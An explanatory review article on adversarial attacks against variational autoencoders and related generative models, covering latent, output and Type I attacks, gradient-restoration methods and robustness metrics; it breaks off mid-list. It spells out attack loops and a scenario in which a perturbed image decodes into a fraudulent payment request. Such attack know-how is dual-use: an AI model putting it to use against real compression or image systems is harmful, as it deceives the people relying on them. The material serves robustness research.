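# Adversarial robustness of variational autoencoders and other generative models, and why classifiers are studied more

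## What is a variational autoencoder, and what does it mean to attack one?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an input, usually an image, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. It is also a generative model, because the part that rebuilds inputs can turn random numbers into a new image that resembles the training data. Kingma and Welling introduced the design in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). VAEs are now also used in larger systems, including the image generator Stable Diffusion.

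In the same year, another group of researchers showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. Most early work on such attacks dealt with classifiers, networks that assign an input to a category. A VAE does not assign categories, so what counts as an attack on one is less obvious and depends on how the model works.

### One image through the model

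An ordinary autoencoder consists of two networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder. Given a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits, the encoder compresses the image's 784 pixel values into, say, 20 numbers, called the latent code. The decoder then expands those 20 numbers back into 784 pixel values. Training brings the output closer to the input, and the autoencoder can't simply copy the pixels because the latent code has far fewer numbers than the image.

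This works well enough for compression but badly for generating new images. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that nothing stops the codes from collapsing into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and a point from an empty region decodes to something meaningless. The VAE addresses this by treating the code as a random quantity. Its encoder produces a distribution over codes instead of a single code (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026).

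A VAE uses two distributions over codes. The prior, p(z), describes codes when no image is given, and it is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The approximate posterior, q(z|x), describes which codes are plausible for a given image x. For the 7, the encoder outputs 40 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 20 dimensions, which define a narrow Gaussian over codes. This posterior is approximate because the exact one requires an integral over all possible codes, which nobody can compute when the decoder is a neural network.

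The model then draws one code from the cloud:

z = mean + standard deviation × noise

The noise comes from a standard Gaussian. If the encoder gives a dimension the mean 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.3, and the noise is −0.5, that dimension of the code is 1.2 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 1.05. This way of sampling, called the reparameterisation trick, keeps the randomness outside the network. The code then depends smoothly on the encoder's outputs, which makes it possible to calculate during training how a small change to any weight affects the result. An attacker can use the same kind of calculation to find how a small change to any pixel affects the result.

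Finally, the decoder turns the 20 numbers into 784 probabilities, each the chance that a particular pixel contains ink. If the reconstruction succeeds, the pixels with high probabilities form a 7. To generate a new digit, the user skips the encoder, draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model assigns to the training images. That probability involves the same impossible integral, so training maximises a lower limit on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

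ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term is E[log p(x|z)], where E is the average over codes z drawn from q(z|x). If a pixel of the 7 contains ink and the decoder gives ink a probability of 0.9 there, the pixel contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it contributes about −2.30. The sum over all 784 pixels rises as the reconstruction improves.

The other part is a KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalises an approximate posterior that strays from the prior. Kingma and Welling give a closed formula for the Gaussian case, in which each dimension with mean μ and standard deviation σ costs

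½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL term, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8. The KL term therefore penalizes the encoder for putting an image far from the origin or making its code too precise. The reconstruction term favors precise codes that the decoder can tell apart, so every VAE is a compromise between the two. If the noise shrinks to zero and the KL term disappears, the VAE becomes an ordinary autoencoder, as *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) points out.

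The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-probability of an image because that log-probability equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the exact one, and a KL divergence is never negative. Kingma and Welling's later monograph, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), explains that raising the ELBO therefore both improves the generative model and brings the encoder's approximation closer to the exact posterior.

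The objective is a sum over the images in the training set. It has no explicit term for images very close to the 7, which are the ones an attacker searches through.

### Adversarial perturbations of a classifier

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a trained classifier f and an image x that it labelled correctly, then picked a different label l. They looked for the smallest change r, called the adversarial perturbation, such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel stayed within its allowed range. In the examples they show, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

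Such perturbations do far more damage than random noise. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to 0% with changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, which is why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations".

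Researchers measure how small a perturbation is with a norm, a formula that reduces it to one number. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. In the best-known picture from Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation changes the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon". Its L∞ norm is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

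Attacks come with two kinds of goal. An untargeted attack only tries to get the answer wrong, and any wrong label will do. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular label that the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the difference for the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack due to Goodfellow and colleagues:

- untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the true label)
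- targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the chosen label)

The loss measures how badly the classifier's answer fits a label, and its gradient indicates whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss. The attack changes every pixel by ε, either to make the true label fit worse (the untargeted version) or to make the chosen label fit better (the targeted version).

### Adversarial perturbations of a VAE

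Some definitions of an adversarial example cover more than wrong labels. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes one as a natural-looking input, made by a small perturbation, that leads the model to "give the wrong output". For a VAE, the output is a whole image. An adversarial perturbation of the 7 is therefore a small change that leaves the picture looking like a 7 to a person but stops the decoder from rebuilding that 7.

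The untargeted and targeted goals carry over from classifiers, as Tabacof, Tavares and Valle explained in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016), one of the first works on the subject. An untargeted attack aims to ruin the reconstruction. A targeted attack, which they attempted and considered more dramatic, aims to make the model reconstruct a completely different but valid image, such as a clean 0 instead of a 7. The output can also be a smudge or half-formed digit anywhere between the two, and there is no label that flips, so researchers have no built-in test of success.

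In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) let the attacker aim for any output of a chosen class rather than one specific picture. They also mention an attacker who wants the same digit back in a different style, perhaps to help with forgery.

An attack on a VAE must leave the altered input looking like the original, because a VAE that receives a picture of a 0 and returns a 0 has worked correctly. In one test on photographed house numbers, Kos and colleagues tried to turn 12 images of other digits into zeros, and 11 of the reconstructions came out as zeros. That count overstates the attack's success, because two of the 12 altered inputs looked like zeros themselves and two more could pass for either digit, depending on where the viewer looked.

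Drawing the code at random seems to give little protection against such attacks, even though the attacker cannot predict the noise. Kos and colleagues ran their main experiments without noise, using the mean as the code, and then checked the effect of sampling. On most examples the visible change was small, and the attack generally still worked.

### Where a perturbation can enter

So far the attacker has changed the image that goes into the encoder. That is one of three possible entry points.

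An attacker can also target the code, the numbers passed to the decoder. They can steer the output by changing individual dimensions of the code or replacing it entirely, without having to deceive the encoder. This gives them more power, but it requires access to the inside of the system. The usual requirement that a perturbation be invisible also no longer makes sense, because people don't normally look at codes.

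The remaining entry point is the training data. An attacker can tamper with examples before or during training, which corrupts the model's weights. Security researchers call this poisoning, and they use "evasion" for altering the inputs to a finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for NIST, the US standards institute, lists both among the most widely studied attacks.

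Some people perturb images to protect them. PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, for example, add perturbations to prevent unauthorised edits with an image generator. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tests a modified version of Stable Diffusion's VAE against these three tools and against attacks on the training process. A more robust encoder would weaken the protection as well as the attacks.

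### A scenario: the harmless image that decompresses into something else

Attackers have a clear motive to fool a classifier, since a wrong label can get a forbidden image past a filter. Kos and colleagues thought the motive for attacking a generative model, such as a VAE, needed explaining, and they proposed one based on compression.

A sender and a receiver can save bandwidth when exchanging images over a network by sharing a trained VAE. The sender runs the encoder and transmits only the code, and the receiver runs the decoder. With the model that Kos and colleagues used for MNIST, the sender transmits 50 numbers instead of 784.

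The attacker cannot tamper with the transmission but has a copy of the VAE. The attacker knows that the sender likes to share pictures of kittens, so they put up a web page with a kitten picture that contains a computed perturbation. The sender sees a kitten, compresses the picture and transmits the code. The receiver's decoder then produces an image the attacker chose, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account, and the receiver has no reason to doubt that it came from the sender.

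Sender and receiver can also be separated by time. A surveillance system might compress its video for storage and analyse the decompressed frames later. An attacker who controls what the camera records could then influence the frames being analysed.

The attacker's most demanding requirement is access to the model, because the attack works by calculating how changes to the pixels affect the code or the output. Kos and colleagues assume this access. The requirement is less strict for classifiers, since Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for one network often fools another network trained on different data. The attacker also needs a way to get an image to the sender and at least a few examples of the kind of output wanted, but doesn't need the original training set or control over the channel. The attacks take little computing time, and the slowest one Kos and colleagues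 tested produced a thousand altered images in about 15 minutes.

The scenario also rests on conditions that are less favourable to the attacker. Kos and colleagues assume that the VAE can already produce the kind of image the attacker wants. A model trained only on kittens has probably never learned to draw a payment request, so the bank-account example needs a VAE trained on a much broader range of images. The attack also requires that nobody check the result. The sender has the shared VAE too, and could notice the switch by decoding the image before transmitting it. Kos and colleagues used the scenario as motivation and did not carry it out. Their experiments used digits, house numbers and small pictures of faces, and they did not attack any of the neural compression schemes that others had proposed by then.

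### Other generative models

VAEs are one family among several, and the entry points differ from one family to the next.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Training sets the two against each other until the generator's images pass for real. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to attacks. A standard GAN has no encoder, and so no input image to perturb. The hybrid VAE-GAN, which Kos and colleagues also attacked, is a VAE trained with an added discriminator, so it has an encoder and an input image.

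Normalising flows transform an image into a code through a chain of invertible steps. Every image has exactly one code, with as many dimensions as the image itself, and running the chain backwards recovers the image. Because the steps are invertible, the model can calculate the exact probability density of an image, whereas a VAE can calculate only a lower bound on it.

A diffusion model is trained on images with varying amounts of random noise added, and it learns to estimate what to remove. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. Stable Diffusion runs this process on the latent codes of a VAE instead of on pixels, so when someone uses it to edit an existing picture, the VAE's encoder processes that picture first.

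## How can a small change to an input change its latent code and reconstruction?

Training a VAE adjusts its weights while the images stay fixed. An attack keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the pixels of one image instead. The decoder receives only the latent code, so if the encoder gives an altered image of a 7 the code of a 0, the decoder draws a 0. Most attacks therefore look for a small change to the pixels that causes a large change in the latent code.

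### The latent attack

Tabacof and colleagues wrote the latent attack as a minimisation problem, and Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, used the same one. Given an image x and a target image, the attacker looks for the change d that minimises

KL(q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|x_target)) + C · ‖d‖

while every pixel of x + d stays between black and white. The KL divergence measures how far the code of the altered image is from the target's code, and ‖d‖ is the size of the change. The constant C sets how much the attacker is willing to alter the image to get closer to the target.

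In practice the attack runs as a loop:

1. Encode the target image once and store its means and standard deviations.
2. Start from the original image plus a tiny random change.
3. Encode the altered image and calculate the sum above.
4. Work out, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would lower the sum.
5. Move every pixel slightly in the helpful direction, without leaving the valid range.
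6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the sum stops falling, then decode the result to see what the attack achieved.

For two Gaussians, the KL divergence has a closed formula. A dimension where the altered image has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the target has μ_t and σ_t, contributes

log(σ_t/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ_t)²)/(2σ_t²) − ½

If both standard deviations are 1, a gap of 1 between the means adds 0.5 to the KL divergence. If both are 0.1, the same gap adds 50. The attack therefore prioritizes matching the dimensions that the encoder specifies most precisely for the target.

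The gap between codes can also be measured in other ways. Tabacof and colleagues found the plain L2 distance good enough for ordinary autoencoders, but the KL divergence worked better for VAEs. Kos and colleagues still used the L2 distance on VAEs, comparing only the means. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the KL divergence in both directions, which makes the measure symmetric.

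No single value of C is right, because there is no clear point at which the attack has succeeded. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran each attack with 51 values, from 0 to about a million. The alternative is to replace the penalty with a fixed maximum size for d. Tabacof and colleagues considered a limit low enough to make the change imperceptible, but the reconstructions then looked too different from the target.

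Kos and colleagues also used the average of many images' codes as the target code. An attacker who wants a 0 with a particular slant or stroke width, but has no such picture, can average the codes of a few zeros whose slants or widths fall on either side of the desired one.

Some VAEs have a code with several levels, where the top levels determine the image's overall layout and the lower ones add detail. Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a large model of this kind that can generate realistic faces, on 45 pairs of faces. The attack worked best when it matched only the top levels of the target's code. They measured similarity on a perceptual scale from 0 to 1. When the attack matched two levels, the altered inputs scored 0.97 against the originals, while their reconstructions scored 0.65 against the target's reconstruction and 0.25 against the original's. When the attack tried to match eight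 levels, the reconstructions were slightly closer to the original's (0.46) than to the target's (0.42).

### A worked example

Suppose an image has one pixel and the encoder multiplies it by 5. The target's code is 2 higher than the original's. Changing the pixel by d moves the code by 5d and leaves a gap of 5d − 2. With both terms squared to keep the algebra simple, the attacker minimises

(5d − 2)² + C · d²

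Setting the derivative to zero gives 10(5d − 2) + 2Cd = 0, so

d = 10/(25 + C)

With C = 0, the size of the change isn't penalized, and the attack reaches the target with d = 0.4. With C = 25, d is 0.2, which moves the code by 1, half the distance to the target. With C = 100, d is only 0.08, and the code moves a fifth of the distance.

The encoder's multiplier matters even more than C. If the encoder multiplies its input by k, the attack covers k²/(k² + C) of the distance. When k rises from 5 to 50 and C stays at 25, the attack covers 99% of the distance by changing the input by about 0.04. The attack on the more sensitive encoder is therefore both smaller and more successful.

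The actual latent attack penalizes ‖d‖ rather than its square, which matters when C is large. The best change in the example becomes d = (20 − C)/50 for C up to 20 and exactly zero for larger C. The valid pixel range can also keep an attack from reaching its target. If the pixel starts at 0.8 and white is 1, it can increase by at most 0.2, which moves the code at most halfway to the target, even when C = 0.

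A real image has many pixels, which helps the attacker. If an encoder multiplies each of 784 pixels by either 0.2 or −0.2 and adds up the results, the attacker can move the code by 2 by changing each pixel by only 0.013 in the right direction. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and changes of the same size typically move the code by about 0.07. This fits a control test by Kos and colleagues, who added random noise as large as their adversarial changes and saw no significant effect on the reconstructions.

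Real encoders aren't linear, so the multipliers change as the image changes. The attack therefore takes many small steps and recalculates which direction to move in at each one.

### The output attack

The attacker ultimately cares about the picture that comes out, so it may seem more natural to aim for that directly. The output attack replaces the KL term with the distance between the decoded output and the target:

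distance(decoder(encoder(x + d)), target) + C · ‖d‖

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used the L2 distance between the output and the target image, while Kos and colleagues compared the output with the VAE's reconstruction of the target. The second goal is more realistic because the VAE may be unable to reproduce the target exactly, but its decoder can certainly produce the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues reused the VAE's training loss and changed only the reconstruction term.

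The output attack is slower because it must run the decoder at every step, and the gradient must pass back through both the decoder and the encoder to reach the pixels. Tabacof and colleagues only managed to blur the reconstructions with this attack, but Kos and colleagues later made it work well on some datasets.

### The classifier attack

Kos and colleagues also tried turning the problem into an attack on a classifier. They froze the trained model and trained a small classifier to recognise the digit from its latent code. They then perturbed the image until the classifier gave the label they wanted. Any existing attack on classifiers can do this, but the attacker needs labelled examples of the target class and at least one other class.

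The classifier was 98% accurate on the latent codes of unaltered MNIST images. On the altered images, its accuracy fell to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to about 2% for the other. The attack was much less successful at making the reconstructions look like the target digit. When the target was a 4, an automatic check labelled none of the reconstructions as a 4, and most of them looked like a 5.

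Kos and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the classifier, which sometimes gives a confident label to a code far from any that the training images produce. The decoder can't turn such a code into a plausible digit. Fooling a classifier attached to a VAE is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can control the VAE's reconstructions.

### Comparing the three attacks

Kos and colleagues ran these attacks on a VAE and a VAE-GAN, but they mostly show results for the VAE-GAN because its reconstructions are sharper. The latent codes had 50 dimensions for MNIST, 1,024 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and 2,048 for CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 celebrity faces. On MNIST, each attack ran for 1,000 steps.

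The size of the changes and the time they took on the two digit datasets were as follows. The root-mean-square (RMS) change is the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which makes images of different sizes comparable.

| Attack | MNIST: L2 norm | MNIST: RMS change | MNIST: seconds per 1,000 images | SVHN: L2 norm | SVHN: RMS change | SVHN: seconds per 1,000 images |
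|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 2.96 | 0.105 | 236 | 2.80 | 0.051 | 242 |
| Output | 3.68 | 0.131 | 734 | 2.36 | 0.043 | 895 |
| Classifier | 3.36 | 0.120 | 277 | 1.77 | 0.032 | 274 |

On MNIST, the latent and output attacks worked about equally well, but the latent attack needed smaller changes and took less than a third of the time. In one comparison, with single images as targets, Kos and colleagues report success rates for the two attacks that are identical to two decimal places. They say this is expected because the target images were the same. But the two attacks minimise different quantities, so the match is still odd, and one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

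The gap between the attacks was much wider on SVHN. In 100 attempts to produce a zero, the latent attack gave a convincing reconstruction of a zero about 85 times and the output attack about 5 times. The classifier attack failed there at every setting tested.

Part of the SVHN gap may come from the settings. Both attacks used the same weight on the size of the change, but one balanced it against a distance between codes and the other against a loss over thousands of pixel values, so the same weight doesn't mean the same trade-off. The output attack also made smaller changes, with a mean L2 norm of 2.36 compared with 2.80. Kos and colleagues don't compare the attacks at equal perturbation sizes, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the objective itself.

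The order reversed on CelebA. Faces have no natural classes as digits do, so Kos and colleagues left out the classifier attack and judged the pictures by eye. Most of the latent attack's reconstructions resembled the target face very well, but the output attack did even better with slightly smaller changes (an L2 norm of 8.98 versus 9.78, and an RMS change of 0.081 versus 0.088). Their conclusion that the latent attack consistently gives the best results therefore holds for the digits but not for the faces.

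These results all come from decoding the mean code, but most of the attacks also worked in the separate test with sampled codes. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues instead accounted for the randomness of sampling by repeating every attack 128 times and averaging the results.

A single large step was much less effective than many small ones. Kos and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on 100 MNIST digits, using the single-step fast gradient sign method on the output loss. None of the VAE's reconstructions turned into a different digit, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did.

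### The untargeted attack

An attacker who only wants to spoil the reconstruction doesn't need a target. The untargeted attack looks for the change that moves the code as far as possible from where it started:

maximise the distance between the codes of x + d and x, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ δ

The limit δ is essential because, in the one-pixel example, the squared movement of the code is 25d², which keeps growing as d grows. Replacing the limit with a penalty on size, as in the targeted attack, doesn't help, because the attacker would then maximise 25d² − C · d², or (25 − C) · d². If C is below 25, a larger change is always better, and if C is above 25, the best change is none at all. With a limit of 0.1 on d, the best attack uses the whole 0.1 and moves the code by 0.5.

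Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted latent attack without limiting how much the input could change, and it usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example. The valid pixel range does limit the change, but so loosely that the attacker can replace the image with a completely different one.

When the input change d is small, Kuzina and colleagues simplify the problem with the encoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each dimension of the mean code changes per unit of change in each pixel. Multiplying this table by d gives the approximate change in the code. The table depends only on the original image, so the attacker calculates it once.

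The code moves furthest when the whole allowed change is in the direction that the encoder amplifies most. Suppose an input has two pixels, the encoder multiplies one by 5 and the other by 1, and each product becomes a separate dimension of the code. If the change to the input has an L2 limit of 0.1, changing only the first pixel moves the code by up to 0.5, changing only the second moves it by up to 0.1, and changing both equally moves it by up to about 0.36.

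In practice, several perturbations can work well on the same image. Kuzina and colleagues found that starting the search from different points led to different perturbations, so they calculated six for each of 50 pictures of clothing.

The same approach works on other parts of the model. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) describes the published attacks on VAEs with one template: the attacker chooses a part of the model, a way to measure differences in its output, and a limit on the norm of the input change. If the chosen part includes the decoder, this is the maximum damage attack, in which the attacker tries to change the reconstruction as much as possible.

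### Why an attack can stall

All of these attacks rely on gradients, so an attack may fail simply because the gradient is too weak to follow. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, trace this to layers that amplify some directions strongly and shrink others almost to zero. The gradient passes back through every layer from the output to the pixels, and these layers remove most of its signal in the directions they shrink.

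In a linear model, a weak gradient means the model is robust, because the output responds weakly to changes of any size. A neural network can respond weakly to a small change but strongly to a slightly larger one in the same direction. The attack's optimiser then stops where the gradient is weak, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

Their method, called GRILL, adds up how much the perturbation has changed the values in each intermediate layer and multiplies the total by the change in the output. If A is that total and B is the output change, the product rule gives

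gradient of (A · B) = A · (gradient of B) + B · (gradient of A)

When the output gradient fades, the term containing the gradient of A can still guide the attack, and it counts for more when the output has already changed a lot. Adding up the layer changes without multiplying by B gave weaker attacks in the paper's tests.

Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders, looking for a single perturbation that would damage the reconstructions of many images. The improvement was largest on NVAE, where many layers have the problem, and they report 38% to 57% more output distortion than existing attacks achieved. On DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder, the gain over the strongest existing attack was 14% to 16%. GRILL made little difference on β-VAE (a standard VAE with an adjustable weight on the KL term), whose layers are less affected by the problem.

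This pattern mostly supports their explanation. The exception is TC-VAE, a model trained to keep the dimensions of its code independent, where GRILL gained up to 13% even though no layer had the problem severely, so GRILL must also help in some other way. The comparison on NVAE and DiffAE also leaves out output attacks, because running those decoders at every step took too much computation. Still, an attack's failure on a deep model is weaker evidence of robustness than a failure on a small VAE.

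### A large change that leaves the reconstruction almost the same

A VAE can also fail in the opposite way, where the input changes beyond recognition but the output stays almost the same. *Type I Attack for Generative Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020) turns a handwritten 1 into meaningless noise that the VAE still reconstructs as a clean 1.

The terms Type I and Type II attack come from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) introduced the distinction for classifiers. In one of its examples of a Type I attack, a face changes significantly but a network still recognises the same person. The usual small perturbations are Type II attacks, because the model fails to recognise something that is still there.

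To attack a VAE through its input, Sun and colleagues minimise

‖decoder(encoder(x)) − x_original‖ − λ · ‖x − x_original‖

This keeps the reconstruction close to the original image while pushing the input away from that image, and λ balances the two goals. The attack stops when the input has moved beyond one threshold and the reconstructions still differ by less than a second threshold.

With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the MNIST inputs changed by an average RMS of 0.611, while their reconstructions changed by only 0.059. The inputs and reconstructions changed by 0.270 and 0.021 on SVHN, and by 0.308 and 0.029 on CelebA. All three reconstruction changes were smaller than the VAE's ordinary reconstruction errors, which were 0.099, 0.036 and 0.040 respectively. Two face-recognition systems also classified the CelebA reconstructions from before and after the attack as the same person.

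Because this attack tends to produce random-looking noise, Sun and colleagues also searched for a latent code far from the original's that decodes to a new image, which the VAE then reconstructs much like the original. On MNIST, the inputs changed less, at 0.213, and the reconstructions changed more, at 0.095. In a related search on StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces, they made large changes to an internal code that controls the picture's style, and the face stayed recognisably the same.

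Compression makes this kind of failure hard to avoid. In the two-pixel example, if the code doesn't depend at all on the less sensitive pixel, an attacker can change that pixel by any amount without changing the code. A linear encoder that reduces 784 pixels to 20 numbers must have at least 764 independent directions in which the image can change without changing the code. Real encoders are nonlinear, but the same is approximately true for small changes around any image. An encoder can be very sensitive in a few directions and barely sensitive in the rest, so the same VAE can be vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

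Defending a model against one type of attack may not protect it against the other. *Adversarial Attack Type I* reports that training a classifier against one type helped only against that type, and that detectors built for small perturbations missed most Type I examples. Sun and colleagues expect the same for generative models but tested no defences.

They consider Type I attacks potentially as dangerous as attacks on classifiers, for instance when a VAE compresses images for transmission. But the danger seems smaller than in the kitten scenario, because the sender would have to choose to transmit an image that looks like noise, and anyone who compared the input with its reconstruction would immediately see that they don't match.

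## How do researchers measure whether a generative model is robust?

A VAE doesn't output a class label, so researchers have to choose what to compare before and after an attack. They can compare the latent codes, the reconstructed pixels or, for images of digits, the digit a person would read in the reconstruction. The choice matters because the same model can appear robust by one measure but not by another.

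Nearly all of these scores also depend on the attack used. A weak attack makes any model look robust, so a good score only shows that the model withstood the attacks tried. A certified bound avoids this problem because it is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a given size.

### Distances between codes

The simplest measure is how far the attack moves the code. If μ(x) is the mean code of the original image and x′ is the attacked image, the L2 distance between the codes is

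‖μ(x′) − μ(x)‖

Measuring how far a perturbation moves the latent code requires only the encoder, with no labels or target image. But the scale of a latent code is arbitrary. If someone doubles every mean and standard deviation that the encoder produces and makes the decoder halve each code before using it, the reconstructions don't change, but the same perturbation moves the codes twice as far.

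The KL divergence between the two approximate posteriors doesn't have this problem, because it measures the gap between the means relative to the standard deviations. Kuzina and colleagues use a symmetric version in their 2021 study and call it Ω:

Ω = average of ½ KL(q(z|x′) ‖ q(z|x)) + ½ KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x′))

The average covers all attacked images. A low Ω means the attack barely moved the codes, which should indicate a robust encoder.

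For targeted attacks, researchers can also report the attacker's final loss, which is the lowest value the latent attack reached for its objective. This objective is the KL divergence from the target's code plus C times the size of the change.

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) used this loss in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* to compare standard VAEs with models they had trained to resist attacks. A high loss here means the model is robust, because the attacker couldn't get close to the target's code with a small change to the image. The loss requires no extra computation, since the attack already calculates it in order to minimise it.

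### Why attack losses of different models are hard to compare

A KL divergence depends on the variance of the approximate posterior as well as on the means, so the same gap between means produces a larger divergence when the posteriors are narrow. Suppose two VAEs have the same decoder and the same mean codes, but the first encoder gives every dimension a standard deviation of 1 and the second gives 0.1. If the user decodes the mean code, an attack does the same damage to both, but the KL divergence is 100 times larger for the second.

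Willetts and colleagues measured the posterior standard deviations of three VAEs trained on CelebA and found that these depended on the training objective. The β-TCVAE, whose training objective penalises dependence between the dimensions of the code, had wider posteriors than the β-VAE.

For the same gap between means, wider posteriors make the KL divergence smaller, which distorts both KL-based measures. It lowers Ω, making the model look more robust, but it also lowers the attacker's final loss, making the model look less robust.

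The final loss has other problems. Willetts and colleagues ran their attacks with 50 values of C, from about a millionth to about a million, and pooled the results. At the largest values, the attacker's best option is to leave the image almost unchanged, so the loss is just the KL divergence between the codes of two ordinary images. That measures how far apart the encoder places different images, not how well it resists an attack. In a VAE with several levels of codes, the loss also sums one KL term per level, so a deeper model can have a higher loss just because it has more terms.

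Willetts and colleagues designed the Seatbelt-VAE, a model with several levels of codes. At its strongest regularisation settings, the attacker's loss on images of chairs and 3D faces grew by a factor of about ten million, while the negative log-likelihood of the target image, which is closer to what a viewer would notice, only doubled. Both increases suggest more robustness, but the first doesn't mean the model is ten million times more robust. With a standard deviation of 0.001, a gap of 1 between the means in a single dimension adds 500,000 to the KL divergence in the attacker's loss.

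### Distances between reconstructions

The receiver in the kitten scenario sees the decoded image and never sees the code, so it makes sense to measure the damage there. If x̂ is the reconstruction of the original and x̂′ the reconstruction of the attacked image, the simplest measures are

- untargeted: ‖x̂′ − x̂‖, which is large if the attack succeeds
- targeted: ‖x̂′ − x_target‖, which is small if the attack succeeds

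Pixel distances are easy to calculate but often disagree with human perception. For example, an image might contain a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and ten pixels tall, on a black background. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 20 pixels, an L2 distance of about 4.5. Erasing it changes only ten pixels, a distance of about 3.2, so by this measure erasing the stroke is a smaller change than shifting it slightly.

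Willetts and colleagues instead report the negative log-likelihood of the target given the attacked code z′:

−log p(x_target|z′)

A higher value means a less successful attack. If the decoder models pixels as Gaussian with a fixed variance, the value is the squared pixel distance multiplied by one constant and added to another, so the stroke example applies here too.

The likelihood also depends on how well the model can reconstruct the target. Suppose a sharp VAE gives a target image a negative log-likelihood of 100 when it decodes the target's own code, while a blurry VAE gives 200. An attack that matches the target's code perfectly will score 100 against the sharp model and 200 against the blurry one, so the blurry model looks twice as robust even though the attack succeeded completely. Subtracting each model's score for the target's own code would remove this difference. Willetts and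 colleagues instead checked for the problem using the L2 distance between the targets and the attacked outputs, and concluded that poorer reconstructions did not explain why attacks on their models failed.

Structural similarity (SSIM) tries to stay closer to what people notice. It compares two images one small window at a time. If m is the average brightness in a window, s is the standard deviation and s_xy is the covariance between the two windows, then

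SSIM = [(2·m_x·m_y + c₁) · (2·s_xy + c₂)] / [(m_x² + m_y² + c₁) · (s_x² + s_y² + c₂)]

The terms with m compare brightness, and the terms with s compare contrast and pattern. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the images and multiplies the results, with a weight for each size. Brightness counts only in the smallest copy. Two identical images score 1.

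Kuzina and colleagues calculate MS-SSIM for three pairs of images:

- the attacked input and the original, where a score near 1 means the change is hard to see
- the reconstructions of those two images, where a low score means the attack did damage
- the reconstructions of the attacked input and the target, where a high score means a targeted attack worked

An MS-SSIM score is hard to interpret without a baseline. CelebA's faces are all in roughly the same place in the frame, so two unrelated faces probably share a fair amount of structure. A similarity of 0.5 to the target could mean the attack was very successful, or it could be close to the similarity between any two faces. The similarity between the clean reconstructions of the original and the target would provide the baseline, but Kuzina and colleagues don't report it.

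### Whether the picture's meaning has changed

If a 7 turns into a 0, the exact pixels may not matter much. Kos and colleagues therefore used the classifier that they had trained on latent codes to count successful attacks automatically. They couldn't simply classify the attacked code, because the classifier is easier to fool than the decoder. Instead they decoded the attacked code, encoded the resulting picture again and classified that second code:

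label = classifier(encoder(decoder(encoder(x′))))

Kos and colleagues report that this extra pass raised the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60% on average. They then calculated two success rates, leaving out any image that already belonged to the target class:

- success ignoring the target: the share of attacked images whose label differs from the original's true label
- targeted success: the share whose label is the one the attacker wanted

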